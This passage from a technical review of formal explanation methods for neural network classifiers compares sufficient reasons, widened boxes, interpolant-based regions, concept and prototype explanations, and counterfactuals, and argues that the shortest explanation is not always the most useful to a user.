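If the algorithm widens x3 first, x3 can fall to 2, where 6 + 5·x3 = 16. x1 can then rise to 4 but not fall below 1. The resulting box, x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2, covers 3/4 · 1/2 = 37.5% of the space. If the algorithm widens x1 first, x1 can fall to 1/6, where 6·x1 + 15 = 16, and x3 then cannot fall below 3. This box covers 24%. Both boxes are maximal as defined. The block from the earlier coverage example, x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3, covers 19% and is not maximal, since either lower bound could still fall.

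The first feature takes all the available room to widen, so the instance ends up on the edge of its own box. In the first box, lowering x1 even slightly takes the input outside the guarantee, although the network would still predict class 1. Kolárik and colleagues observe that features early in the order usually get the widest ranges and that the resulting box is typically not the largest possible by volume.

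Trying every order doesn't always solve this. The reason {x2, x3} leaves x1 free, and its boxes are safe when 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2 throughout. Widening x2 first gives a box that covers 23%, and widening x3 first gives 20%. The box x2 ≤ 2.5 and x3 ≥ 2 covers 31%, but neither order can find it because x3 would have to stop at 2, before its slack runs out. Kolárik and colleagues suggest limiting the number of expansion steps, which can produce larger boxes but gives up the guarantee that they are maximal.

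| Condition for class 1 | Inequalities | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x3 = 3 | – | 0% |
| x1 ≥ 1/6, x3 ≥ 3 | 2 | 24.0% |
| x1 ≥ 1, x3 ≥ 2 | 2 | 37.5% |
| x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 3.25, x3 ≥ 1.4 | 3 | 39.6% |
| 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 16 | 1 | 73.3% |
| 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2 | 1 | 91.1% |

The fourth row is the largest box of any kind that contains (1, 1, 3), but it restricts all three features, more than the shortest box does. Excluding the top fifth of x2's range allows x3 to take lower values, which adds more to the box than the exclusion removes. An inflated explanation cannot take this form, because it starts from an irreducible reason, which here leaves at least one feature completely free.

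The difference can be larger. For the instance (4, 4, 1), the only irreducible reason is {x1}, which widens to x1 ≥ 8/3 and covers 33% of the space. Izza and colleagues mention that the algorithm could also start from the complete input and drop each feature whose range grows to its whole domain. In the order x1, x2, x3, this version lowers the bound on x1 to 11/6, frees x2 and cannot lower the bound on x3 below 1. The result, x1 ≥ 11/6 and x3 ≥ 1, covers 41% but has two conditions instead of one. The two remaining features are not an irreducible reason, since x1 = 4 is enough alone, which contradicts Izza and colleagues' remark that the features left over in this way form one.

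### What "largest" should mean

The definition of an inflated explanation does not determine which maximal box is best. Neither of the two boxes from {x1, x3} contains the other, so the containment test that Cooper and Amgoud use to rank reasons favors neither.

Of the two boxes, x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2 has the larger volume, but the other may cover more of the data. If most recorded inputs have x1 near 0.5 and x3 near 3.5, the smaller box contains all of those inputs and the larger one contains none. Volume gives equal weight to every combination of values, including those that never occur, while data coverage depends on which inputs were recorded.

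Kolárik and colleagues also suggest adjusting the feature domains by importance when computing volume. Stretching the scale of an important feature doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies the volume of every box by the same factor, so the weight has to change how the widths combine. For example, if x1's share of its range is cubed in the product, the first box scores (3/4)³ · 1/2 = 0.21 and the second scores (23/24)³ · 1/4 = 0.22, so the second ranks higher. A doctor might want such a weight for a measurement that varies a lot from day to day.

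Volume also becomes hard to use as the number of features grows. A box that allows 90% of the brightness range for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image covers only 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶, of the feature space. If any feature is fixed, the volume is zero, so Kolárik and colleagues propose comparing boxes first by the number of fixed features (the explanation's length) and then by the volume over the remaining ones.

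### Boxes fitted to samples

Statisticians also use boxes to explain decisions, but they usually test a box on a finite set of inputs instead of proving that the decision holds throughout it. In *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023) look for the box around an instance that has the largest coverage among those with a precision of 1. Precision is the share of inputs in the box whose prediction is the same as the instance's or close enough to it. They estimate both quantities from data, so their method needs only the model's outputs and works for any model.

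The main example is a 22-year-old woman who asks a bank for €4,000 over 30 months to buy a car. The model rates the loan as a moderate risk. The table compares part of the box with the range over which each feature can change on its own.

| Feature | Customer | Box | Changing this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19 to 22 | 19 to 75 |
| Amount | 4,000 | 4,000 to 5,389 | 2,127 to 8,424 |
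| Duration (months) | 30 | 26 to 33 | 6 to 44 |
| Housing | rent | rent | own, free or rent |
| Savings | little | any level | any level |

The box is much narrower than the single-feature ranges because it has to hold when all the features change at once, while each of those ranges only has to hold when one feature changes. Like the instance in the example network, the customer is on the edge of the box, at the top of the age range and the bottom of the amount range. If she saw only the box, she would think that turning 23 might change her rating, but according to the last column, changing her age alone never does. The single-feature ranges can't be worked out from the box.

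Dandl and colleagues prove that a maximal box includes the full range of any feature the model does not use, and that a box with a precision of 1 restricts any feature that is relevant near the instance. But a full range doesn't show that the model ignores the feature elsewhere, and they warn that a box covering all genders does not mean the model is fair.

In practice, the boxes often did not meet these conditions. Dandl and colleagues compared methods on six datasets, with four models for each. One method, MaxBox, starts with a large box and cuts away inputs with other predictions. When checked against the training data MaxBox had used, 60% of its boxes were maximal, but only 6% were when checked against newly sampled inputs. Adjusting the edges with new samples raised the 6% to 41%, but took about 56,000 model evaluations per box instead of 184.

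*MAIRE* (Sharma, Reddy and colleagues, 2020) allows some exceptions from the start, typically 5%, and maximises the share of data points inside the box. Shifting an edge slightly usually leaves the number of points inside unchanged, so the count can't guide an optimiser. *MAIRE* therefore replaces the count with a smooth approximation and moves all the edges together in about 2,500 small steps. Moving them together removes the dependence on the order of features, but the search can stop at a box that no small change improves, even though a larger one exists elsewhere. In one example with a tall box and a wide one, the program found the larger but could equally have settled on the other.

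MAIRE also trades precision for shorter explanations. After finding a box, it drops conditions until the explanation is within the user's length limit. It first drops conditions whose removal keeps precision above the threshold. If there are none, it drops the one whose removal lowers precision least. A strict limit can therefore leave the box's precision below the threshold.

Finding the largest box is difficult even when no proof is required. Both papers cite results showing that finding the largest box with no exceptions in a dataset is NP-hard when the number of features is not fixed.

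A statistical guarantee falls between testing and proof. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) take candidate boxes from randomised decision trees, draw n fresh inputs from each, and accept a box only if the network puts all n in the desired class. If less than a fraction R of the box belonged to that class, the box would pass with probability below Rⁿ. Choosing n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(R) keeps this probability below δ. For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this requires at least 459 inputs.

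In the example network, the box x3 ≥ 2 covers half the space, and 99.06% of it belongs to class 1. It meets the 99% standard with one condition, whereas the exact box from {x1, x3} needs two conditions and covers only 37.5% of the space. But x3 ≥ 2 would pass the test only about once in 75 attempts, because 459 draws usually include at least one point outside class 1. The box x3 ≥ 3, which has one such point in 11,520, would pass 96% of the time. The test therefore tends to accept only boxes that are much purer than the 99% it certifies.

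### Regions with slanted sides

Class 1 covers 91% of the example network's feature space, but no single box inside it can cover more than about 41%. The boundary is slanted because a high x1 makes up for a low x3, and a box cannot express this trade-off. Labbaf and colleagues allow explanations of any shape. They define a space explanation of a class c as any formula φ over the features such that every input satisfying φ belongs to c. Sufficient reasons and boxes are special cases, as is the condition 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 16.

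They compute such formulas by Craig interpolation, a logical technique William Craig introduced in 1957. If two formulas A and B cannot both be true, an interpolant is a formula I that A implies, that cannot be true together with B, and that uses only variables occurring in both A and B. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) calls this a Craig separator, because logicians usually start from a formula A that implies a formula C, and define an interpolant as a formula that A implies and that implies C. It notes that the verification literature often uses "interpolant" for both.

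For explanations, A states that the input is the instance, and B states that the input is in the feature space and that the network assigns it a class other than c. A and B contradict each other because the network assigns class c to the instance. They share only the input features, since the hidden neurons occur only in B. An interpolant is therefore a condition on the features that the instance satisfies and that rules out every class other than c, which makes it a space explanation.

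The solver builds the interpolant from its proof that A and B contradict each other. For linear inequalities, such a proof consists of multipliers that make the inequalities add up to an impossibility. Farkas' lemma guarantees that these multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution. For (1, 1, 3), B can be simplified to 6·x1 + 5·x3 − 4·x2 < 0, the condition for class 2:

1. The instance satisfies x1 ≥ 1, x3 ≥ 3 and −x2 ≥ −1.
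2. Multiplying these inequalities by 6, 5 and 4 and adding them gives 6·x1 + 5·x3 − 4·x2 ≥ 17.
3. This contradicts B, which requires the same sum to be below 0.

The inequality in step 2 is an interpolant, and it covers 39% of the space. Any threshold from 17 down to 0 would also work. Halfway, at 8.5, the region covers 70%, and at 0 it covers all of class 1. Labbaf and colleagues call the corresponding algorithms "strong", "mid" and "weak", after the logical strength of the formulas. A weaker formula is true of more inputs, so "weak" gives the most general explanation.

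A real proof also involves the hidden neurons, and the interpolant is usually a list of inequalities joined by "and". Interpolation can also start from an existing reason or box instead of a single instance. Since A implies I, the result always contains the starting region.

The idea that an interpolant explains why one statement follows from another is older than its use on classifiers. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) traces the idea to the philosophers Hintikka and Halonen and adapts it to statistical statements about a network's hidden layers.

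### Interpolants for the heart-attack network

Labbaf and colleagues compared the three kinds of explanation for 303 patients on their heart-attack network, which has 13 features and 50 hidden neurons. A feature counts as relaxed if the explanation no longer fixes it at a single value. The interpolants in the table come from the "weak" algorithm.

| Explanation | Features relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Seconds |
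|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible reason | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Box widened from that reason | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant from the instance | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Interpolant from the box | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

The boxes relaxed twice as many features as the plain reasons did, using about one extra term. But they still fixed 21% of the features on average, or 2.7 of the 13. Labbaf and colleagues strictly limited the number of widening attempts, so a search with more attempts might have done better.

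The interpolants relaxed every feature and took half as long to compute as the plain reasons, because a single proof replaces the feature-by-feature queries, but the resulting formula has 51 inequalities. On the three networks in the study, with 50, 40 and 200 hidden neurons, most of the algorithms produced formulas of about 51, 46 and 209 terms. These counts are close to the numbers of hidden neurons, so most of the inequalities probably describe which neurons are active around the instance, although Labbaf and colleagues do not say so.

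Counting terms is also a poor way to compare the lengths of explanations. The condition x3 = 3 counts as one term, and so does an inequality on a weighted sum of all 13 features, so an interpolant with four terms can contain more numbers than a reason with eight.

One region can relax more features than another without containing it. Labbaf and colleagues compared the boxes with interpolants that started from the instance, and consistently found that each region included inputs that the other lacked. Only interpolants that started from a box were certain to contain that box.

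Many of the 51 inequalities were unnecessary. The deletion algorithm can remove them if it works on inequalities instead of features. Each removal makes the explanation shorter and more general. For interpolants of the "strong" type, the number of inequalities fell from 51 to 3.8, but the time rose from 0.04 to 16.8 seconds. For the "weak" type, the number fell to 6.4, in 8 seconds. A quicker reduction that doesn't guarantee an irreducible result left 44.6 of the 51 inequalities in the "strong" formulas.

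Reduction did not work on larger networks. The thorough version never finished within the two hours allowed for 50 MNIST images. The quick version finished only on formulas from an algorithm called "stronger". Those formulas had 927 terms and relaxed no pixels, and the quick version removed nothing from them. Computing interpolants without reduction took about 10 seconds per image, and they relaxed all the pixels.

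A faster way to get short formulas is to interpolate over only two features and leave the others fixed at the patient's values. After reduction, these formulas averaged 9.4 terms and took 2.5 seconds. They closely follow the decision boundary for pairs such as age and cholesterol, but the guarantee covers only patients with exactly the same values for the other eleven features.

When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, the running time of VeriX, which uses the deletion algorithm, rose steeply, while that of interpolation changed little. Adding hidden layers slowed interpolation more than VeriX.

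Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, address this weakness by using the state of each neuron at the instance. They fix some neurons in that state and, for others, only give the solver a hint about which state to try first. Fixing neurons saves computation but can shrink the region. In the example network, h2 is inactive at (1, 1, 3). Fixing it as inactive gives the condition x2 ≤ x1 + x3, which guarantees class 1 without further case analysis but covers 83% of the space instead of 91%. Their method explained deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle, though they acknowledge that the explanations remain large and complex.

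### What a picture of the region hides

Nobody can draw a region in 13 dimensions, so researchers usually show two features at a time. A slice fixes the other features at the instance's values. A projection includes a pair of values if at least one setting of the other features puts the input inside the region. The two pictures are the same for a box around the instance, because the range for each feature doesn't depend on the values of the others, but they can differ considerably for a slanted region.

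In the example network, the projection of class 1 onto x1 and x3 fills the entire square, because every pair of values belongs to class 1 when x2 is 0. The slice at x2 = 1 fills 98% of the square. The pairs that guarantee class 1 for every value of x2 fill only 73%, and neither the projection nor the slice shows which pairs these are. A reader who took the projection for a guarantee would wrongly conclude that x1 and x3 don't matter. Labbaf and colleagues found the same effect on the heart-attack network, where one type of interpolant filled every projection they plotted but did not cover the whole feature space.

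*Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues) measured the size of such regions by drawing random points from the feature space and counting how many fell inside.

| Type of interpolant | Share of the 13-dimensional space | Average share of two-feature snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.00077% | 0% |
| mid | 0.034% | 34% |
| weak | 0.35% | 49% |

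The figures in the last row are compatible, because a box that allowed 65% of each feature's range would cover 42% of any two-feature plot but only 0.65¹³, or about 0.4%, of the full space. An explanation can therefore cover a large part of every two-feature plot and still exclude more than 99% of possible inputs. A tiny volume in 13 dimensions also doesn't mean that the guarantee fails after a small change to one or two features.

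Leopardi and colleagues also tried to make the formulas readable by extracting the longest line segment inside a region. In one case, the class stays the same as long as age, on a scale from 0 to 1, is between 0.3 and 1 and cholesterol equals 0.24 − 0.096·age. This guarantee is short and still proved, but a line has no volume, so it loses all the coverage that interpolation had gained.

The segment's slope can also mislead. In the example network, class 1 contains three of the four long diagonals of the feature space, all of the same length. Feature x2 rises with x1 along the diagonal from (0, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 4), but falls as x1 rises along the one from (4, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 4). Both are longest segments, so the relation a user infers between x1 and x2 depends on which one the program returns.

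## Is the shortest explanation the best one for the user?

Researchers who rank explanations by length rarely spell out why. The reasoning seems to be this:

1. Shorter explanations are easier to understand.
2. All formal explanations of a decision are equally correct.
3. Nothing else about an explanation matters to the user.

If all three claims are true, the shortest explanation is the best one. Only experiments with people can establish that shorter explanations are easier to understand, but papers on formal explanations usually assume it. Ignatiev and colleagues called this assumption generally accepted in 2019 and did not test it. In their 2026 work on counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledged that interpretability is subjective, but still equated it with succinctness.

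### Do people find shorter explanations easier?

The clearest support comes from *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025), which studied explanations of an automated meeting scheduler. The 127 participants saw a timetable for two meetings and two explanations of why it was better than an alternative. Length was measured by the number of attendees whose preferences an explanation cited. Among participants who compared an explanation citing two preferences with one citing three, 64% found the shorter one easier to understand. Among those who compared two with four, 81% did. The effect sizes (Cramér's V, which here equals the gap between the two shares) were 0.28 and 0.62, where 0 means an even split and 1 means that everyone agreed. Most people in both groups also said they would rather give the shorter explanation to someone else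 (64% and 78%).

Participants said which explanation seemed easier, but the study did not test which one they understood better. The longer explanations may also have included unnecessary preferences. In the framework behind the study, an explanation is valid once the cited costs of the alternative timetable reach the cost of the chosen one, so any further preferences are unnecessary. If the two-preference explanations met that standard, the result supports removing unnecessary features from a sufficient reason. It is less relevant to choosing between two irreducible reasons of different lengths.

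Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, found that people generally rated more detailed explanations higher. They took proofs from a logical reasoning system that predicts events such as fog or illegal fishing, and turned each proof into explanations with different amounts of detail. In an online study, 111 participants each rated six pairs of explanations on seven-point scales for qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness. The difference in ratings was statistically significant on all five questions for 10 of the 18 pairs, though at a lenient 10% level. Five people with a defence background showed a similar pattern.

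Participants preferred more detail only up to a point. They saw no benefit in restated facts, trivial logical steps, or being told that 35 degrees is more than 25. They most valued the general rules that connected the facts to the conclusion. One participant found the shorter explanation for fog disjointed because it listed conditions without explaining what they led to. A sufficient reason has the same shortcoming, since it lists feature values that guarantee a decision without explaining how they lead to it.

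Earlier experiments on explanations of everyday and invented events also gave mixed results. According to Blom and colleagues, Lombrozo found that people generally favoured explanations with fewer causes, but chose the more probable explanation when they knew the probabilities. Lim and Oppenheimer found that people were more satisfied with more complex explanations, and that this effect was stronger when the event itself was complex.

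People's preferences can also differ from how explanations affect them. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) analysed responses from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group got a full answer to "why did you do X?", another got a shorter answer to "why did you do X instead of Y?", and a third got no explanation. When participants later compared both kinds of answer, they preferred the shorter one in two of six scenarios, the full one in two others, and neither clearly in the remaining two. But people who had received the shorter answers trusted both systems more than those who had received full answers. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone.

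In two scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got the full one. Winikoff speculates that overlong or complex explanations may reduce trust. But more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy, and a good explanation of a bad decision should reduce it. The shorter answers also addressed a different question, so length was not the only difference. In one scenario, the short answer explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, and left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants who had not been wondering about tossing probably found the full answer more useful.

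None of these three studies measured whether an explanation helped people perform a task. Winikoff cites a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues that comes closer. In that study, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but they did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

None of the three studies used sufficient reasons for a neural network's decisions. A direct test could give people a reason, show them new inputs and count how often they correctly predicted whether the reason still guaranteed the decision. The explanations in the scheduling study cited two to four preferences, so its results are little help in choosing between explanations of 200 and 300 pixels. People don't read 200 pixels as a list, and 300 that form a recognisable stroke may be easier to take in than 200 scattered ones.

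### A loan with two reasons

Formal explanations with the same guarantee domain are equally correct in terms of sufficiency, but they can differ in generality, as in the earlier example of the lender who approved everyone in one district. A variant of that example with income and debt bands shows how much generality can matter to a user.

Suppose a lender's classifier uses three features: a postcode, with 100 possible values, and an income band and a debt band, each numbered from 0 to 9. It accepts an application if the postcode is 17, or if the income band is at least 5 and the debt band is at most 4. There are two irreducible reasons for accepting an applicant with postcode 17, income band 8 and debt band 2.

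| Reason | Conditions | Coverage with exact values | Coverage after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| postcode = 17 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| income band = 8, debt band = 2 | 2 | 1% | 25% |

With exact values, both reasons cover 100 of the 10,000 possible applications. The second widens to "income band at least 5 and debt band at most 4", which covers 2,500. The postcode can't widen at all, because the classifier treats postcode 17 differently from every other. The classifier accepts 2,575 applications altogether, so the shortest reason accounts for 4% of them and the longer one for 97%. (Some applications satisfy both.)

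Which reason is more useful depends on what the user wants to know. An applicant worried about losing income would want to know about the postcode, because it guarantees acceptance whatever happens to income and debt. An applicant who plans to move house, or a friend in another district who wants to qualify, needs the reason based on income and debt, because it holds in every postcode. An auditor would probably find the postcode more important, since postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, but an explanation chosen for its coverage would leave the postcode out. The claim that only length matters to the user is therefore false, and it would still be false if coverage replaced length.

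For this classifier, the best solution is for the lender to give both reasons, which together have only three conditions. This often isn't practical for a neural network, because a single decision can have more than a million irreducible reasons.

### Which pixels stay

Ignatiev and colleagues had the same difficulty with images in 2019. Their deletion algorithm went through the pixels of an MNIST digit from top left to bottom right. For a "1" and a "3", it removed the top part of the image and kept the bottom. Early in the run, almost all the other pixels are still fixed, so the algorithm can safely drop the pixel it is testing. By the time it reaches the bottom, so many pixels are free that it must keep the rest fixed to rule out the other digit.

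The result was correct and irreducible, but they noted that it gave no reasonable hint of why the network had recognised the digit. It included the bottom half of the image because the algorithm had tested those pixels last. They then tried dropping the pixels farthest from the centre first, assuming that the important part of an image is usually near the middle, and also tried dropping dark pixels before light ones. Each order produced a different explanation for the same network and digit, with the same kind of guarantee.

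None of the pictures for the "1" followed the shape of the digit. The network only had to tell 1 from 3, and the strokes of a "1" often lie within the area that a "3" would cover. As in VeriX's explanations, some background pixels therefore have to stay fixed to rule out the other digit. A reader who expects the highlighted pixels to trace the digit would misread the picture, however few pixels it contains. A caption saying that some pixels rule out a "3" would probably help more than removing another twenty pixels. FaVeX's list of counterfactual pixels, each with an image that changes the class, could be used to write such a caption.

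### Letting the user set the costs

One remedy is to let users say which features they want to see, through penalties like those in the algorithm of Törnblom and colleagues. The formal definition that Ignatiev and colleagues started from in 2019 also allows such penalties, but they set each one to one, so the total is the number of features. Ranking explanations by length is therefore one of many possible preferences, in which every feature carries the same penalty.

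In the loan example, suppose the postcode has a penalty of 3, and income and debt have a penalty of 1 each. The reason based on income and debt then has a total penalty of 2, so it replaces the postcode as the preferred explanation. The penalties only affect which reason the program selects. The verifier still has to prove that the reason is sufficient, so a badly chosen penalty can make an explanation unhelpful but not incorrect.

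This approach assumes that someone can supply the costs, and that the cost of an explanation is the sum of its parts. A sum can't represent the preference of a user who finds debt informative only when income appears beside it. The person who sets the costs may also want to hide a reason. A lender could set the cost of the postcode so high that the postcode almost never appeared in an explanation. It would still appear for an applicant in postcode 17 with income band 2 and debt band 8, who has no other reason, but not for the applicant who has two reasons. An auditor could do the opposite, by giving the postcode a low cost and everything else a high one.

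### Concepts instead of pixels

No choice of costs makes a single pixel meaningful. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, replace pixels with concepts such as "forest" or "harbour". Their method works on the vector of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final stage:

1. For each concept in a vocabulary of 150 to 300, it finds a direction in the space of these vectors. The directions come from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, through a linear map between the two models.
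2. To erase a concept, it changes the vector so that the concept's strength becomes zero, and tries to leave the other concepts as they were.
3. It looks for an irreducible set of concepts that keeps the predicted class when it erases the others.

In one example, "harbour" alone was enough for the class "ship", and in another, "forest" was enough for "deer". These explanations are short, and they are informative because they suggest that the network may be relying on the background. A set of pixels could cover the same trees without making that clear.

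The guarantee for concepts is much weaker than the one for pixels. In principle, the method should check every combination of erased and retained concepts, but 150 concepts have 2¹⁵⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so they only need to erase all the concepts outside the explanation together and run the final stage once. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it for the networks they explain. Even if it holds, the guarantee covers only edited versions of one image's vector, not other images that contain a forest.

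The explanation also depends on whether each direction represents its concept and how cleanly the concept can be erased. With one of the three erasure methods tested, converting the vector into concepts and back often changed a VGG19 network's prediction before any concept had been erased, so that method was dropped for VGG19.

With concepts, too, there can be many explanations to choose between. For satellite images of lakes that one network misclassified as pasture, one combination of methods found an average of more than 10,000 irreducible sufficient sets per image. Canizales and colleagues deal with this by counting how often each set recurs across images that the network classifies in the same way. They report that the shortest sets tend to be the most widely shared, which gives some support to preferring short explanations. But this may be partly because there are far fewer possible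 short sets. A vocabulary of 300 concepts contains 300 sets of one concept and about 4.5 million sets of three, so any particular long set is less likely to recur.

### Explanations in terms of prototypes

A prototype network is an image classifier that divides its internal representation of an image into patches and measures how similar each patch is to stored prototypes, which come from training images. It then adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each class. People can inspect the prototypes, so an explanation might be that this part of the flower resembles that part of a known flower.

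In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) compute how many such comparisons are needed to guarantee the decision. Their simplest method lists prototypes from most to least similar to the image. An unlisted prototype can be no more similar than the last one listed, which limits how much it can add to any class. The method extends the list until no other class can overtake the predicted one. In a type of network called PIP-Net, a patch's similarities to all the prototypes add up to 1, so if the explanation lists similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 for a patch, any other prototype can have a similarity of at most 0.1 there.

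These calculations need no external solver and can take less than a tenth of a second. They prove that every image with the listed similarities gets the same class, but not that the network's measure of similarity matches a person's. The method works only for networks with this design.

The lists can be very long. ProtoPNet's designers, who built the original network of this kind, recommended showing a fixed number of prototypes, in practice the number that belong to one class. For a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, that is about 10, but a guaranteed explanation needed 199 on average. Across the networks and methods that Soria and colleagues tested, the average size ranged from 18 prototypes to more than 10,000 pairs of patches and prototypes.

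Length is also ambiguous when explanations consist of different kinds of items. On the flower dataset, one method for PIP-Net listed 103 prototypes, or 13.5% of the possible prototypes. Another listed 250 pairs of patches and prototypes, or 0.2% of the possible pairs. Soria and colleagues consider the percentage a better basis for comparing architectures, but a person has to read 103 items in the first explanation and 250 in the second.

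### Why not this particular class?

Users often care about one wrong answer more than the rest. For a car, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lets the user name the wrong answer that matters. Its program, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly small changes to them affect the score of the named class. It then uses binary search to find the largest number of top-ranked pixels that can all vary at once, each by up to ε, without the named class overtaking the predicted one.

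The result is an "even if" statement: even if all these pixels change by up to ε, the network will not score "60 km/h" above "stop". The guarantee holds only while the other pixels keep their values. It covers only the named class, so the network could still choose a third class. The program's selection of pixels depends on a heuristic ranking.

A smaller pixel count for ViTaX than for VeriX does not indicate a better explanation, because ViTaX lists pixels that may change and VeriX lists the pixels that have to stay fixed. Wang and colleagues present short explanations as an advantage of ViTaX. On MNIST, it returned 121 pixels on average in 12 seconds, while VeriX returned 472 in 700 seconds. A VeriX explanation with 472 fixed pixels leaves 312 free to vary, and its guarantee holds against every other class.

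For ViTaX, a longer list of pixels gives a stronger guarantee, since the network withstands changes to more of them. If the network is so fragile that varying only the most sensitive pixel breaks the guarantee, the list is empty. Wang and colleagues rightly treat an empty list as a warning, but ranking these explanations from shortest to longest would put it first.

### What would have to change?

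A rejected applicant usually wants to know how to get accepted. The formal counterfactuals of Ignatiev and colleagues guarantee a different outcome, while a contrastive set does not.

The algorithm first finds an irreducible contrastive set, together with an input that differs from the original only in those features and gets a different class. It then computes an irreducible sufficient reason for that new input. This reason always contains all the changed features. If it left one out, restoring that feature to its original value would still give the new class, so a smaller change would have been enough. The other features in the reason are the ones that have to stay fixed.

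Take a loan applicant with postcode 40, income band 3 and debt band 2, whom the lender's classifier rejects. There are two counterfactuals:

- Raise the income band to 5 and keep the debt band at 2. The postcode does not matter.
- Move to postcode 17. Income and debt do not matter.

Both change one feature, but the second is shorter because nothing else has to stay fixed. For most people, it is also worse advice.

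A counterfactual can change few features and still be a long explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues computed counterfactuals for 3,755 decisions by small neural networks on 21 datasets, which had an average of 27 features. The median counterfactual changed only one feature, but 17 others had to keep their values. The whole explanation had a median of 19 features, compared with 15 for an ordinary sufficient reason. Advice to raise your income is easy to remember, for example, but it might be guaranteed to work only if 17 other features stay exactly the same.

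They point out that the applicant does not have to change these other features. That makes the advice easier to follow, but it still depends on those features staying the same. If raising their income takes two years, the applicant's age and length of employment will change in the meantime. Replacing the exact values with ranges would help, as it does for other explanations.

### Guaranteeing the confidence as well as the class

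A sufficient reason guarantees the class, but the network's confidence can still fall almost to the decision boundary. A doctor may need to respond differently to a patient who is clearly at high risk than to one who is just over the threshold. It is easy to strengthen the definition by having the verifier check whether the region contains an input whose score is below a chosen minimum, instead of an input from another class.

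This can separate explanations that are otherwise tied. The instance (1, 1, 3) of the example network has three reasons of equal length and equal coverage. The table gives the lowest score each one guarantees for the example network and for its twin, the network without hidden neurons that classifies every input the same way.

| Features fixed | Lowest score, example network | Lowest score, twin |
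|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 = 1, x3 = 3 | 5 | 5 |
| x2 = 1, x3 = 3 | 3 | 11 |
| all three | 5 | 17 |

In the example network, fixing x1 and x3 preserves the full score of 5, so that reason is the best choice for a user who cares about confidence. In the twin network, fixing x2 and x3 guarantees a higher score than fixing any other pair, but preserving the full score of 17 requires fixing all three features. Unlike ordinary sufficient reasons, explanations that guarantee confidence therefore depend on how a network computes its scores.

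Raising the minimum score, like enlarging the guarantee domain, can lengthen the smallest reason but never shorten it. The extra length is worthwhile only if the score is a good indication of whether the answer is right. A network can give a high score to a wrong answer, and proving that the score will stay high does not make the answer more likely to be right.

### What brevity is good for

Removing an unneeded feature from an explanation almost always improves it, if only because the explanation no longer implies that the feature matters. This is a good argument for irreducible reasons, but not for preferring the smallest of them.

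People also have limited attention, and few applicants will read an explanation with 250 conditions, even if it is correct and very general. The user studies suggest that people notice padding, and that a long explanation can leave them less confident than no explanation. A strict preference for short explanations at least guards against these problems.

Length also has the advantage of requiring no information about the user. Coverage depends on the range of each feature or on a dataset, and somebody with interests of their own has to set the costs. But a count of features is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how the designer defined the features. If the lender combined income and debt into a single yes/no feature called "affordable", both reasons in the loan example would each have one condition, although the classifier would accept exactly the same people. Dividing an image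 into patches instead of pixels has a similar effect.

It is better to limit an explanation's length than to minimize it. Among explanations with at most five conditions, a program could look for the most general one or the one that best fits the user's preferences. The limit would depend on how much the user is willing to read, which experiments can measure. In the loan example, a limit of one condition allows only the explanation based on the postcode. A limit of two also allows the one based on income and debt, from which the applicant who is about to move house can learn that the loan does not depend on the address.
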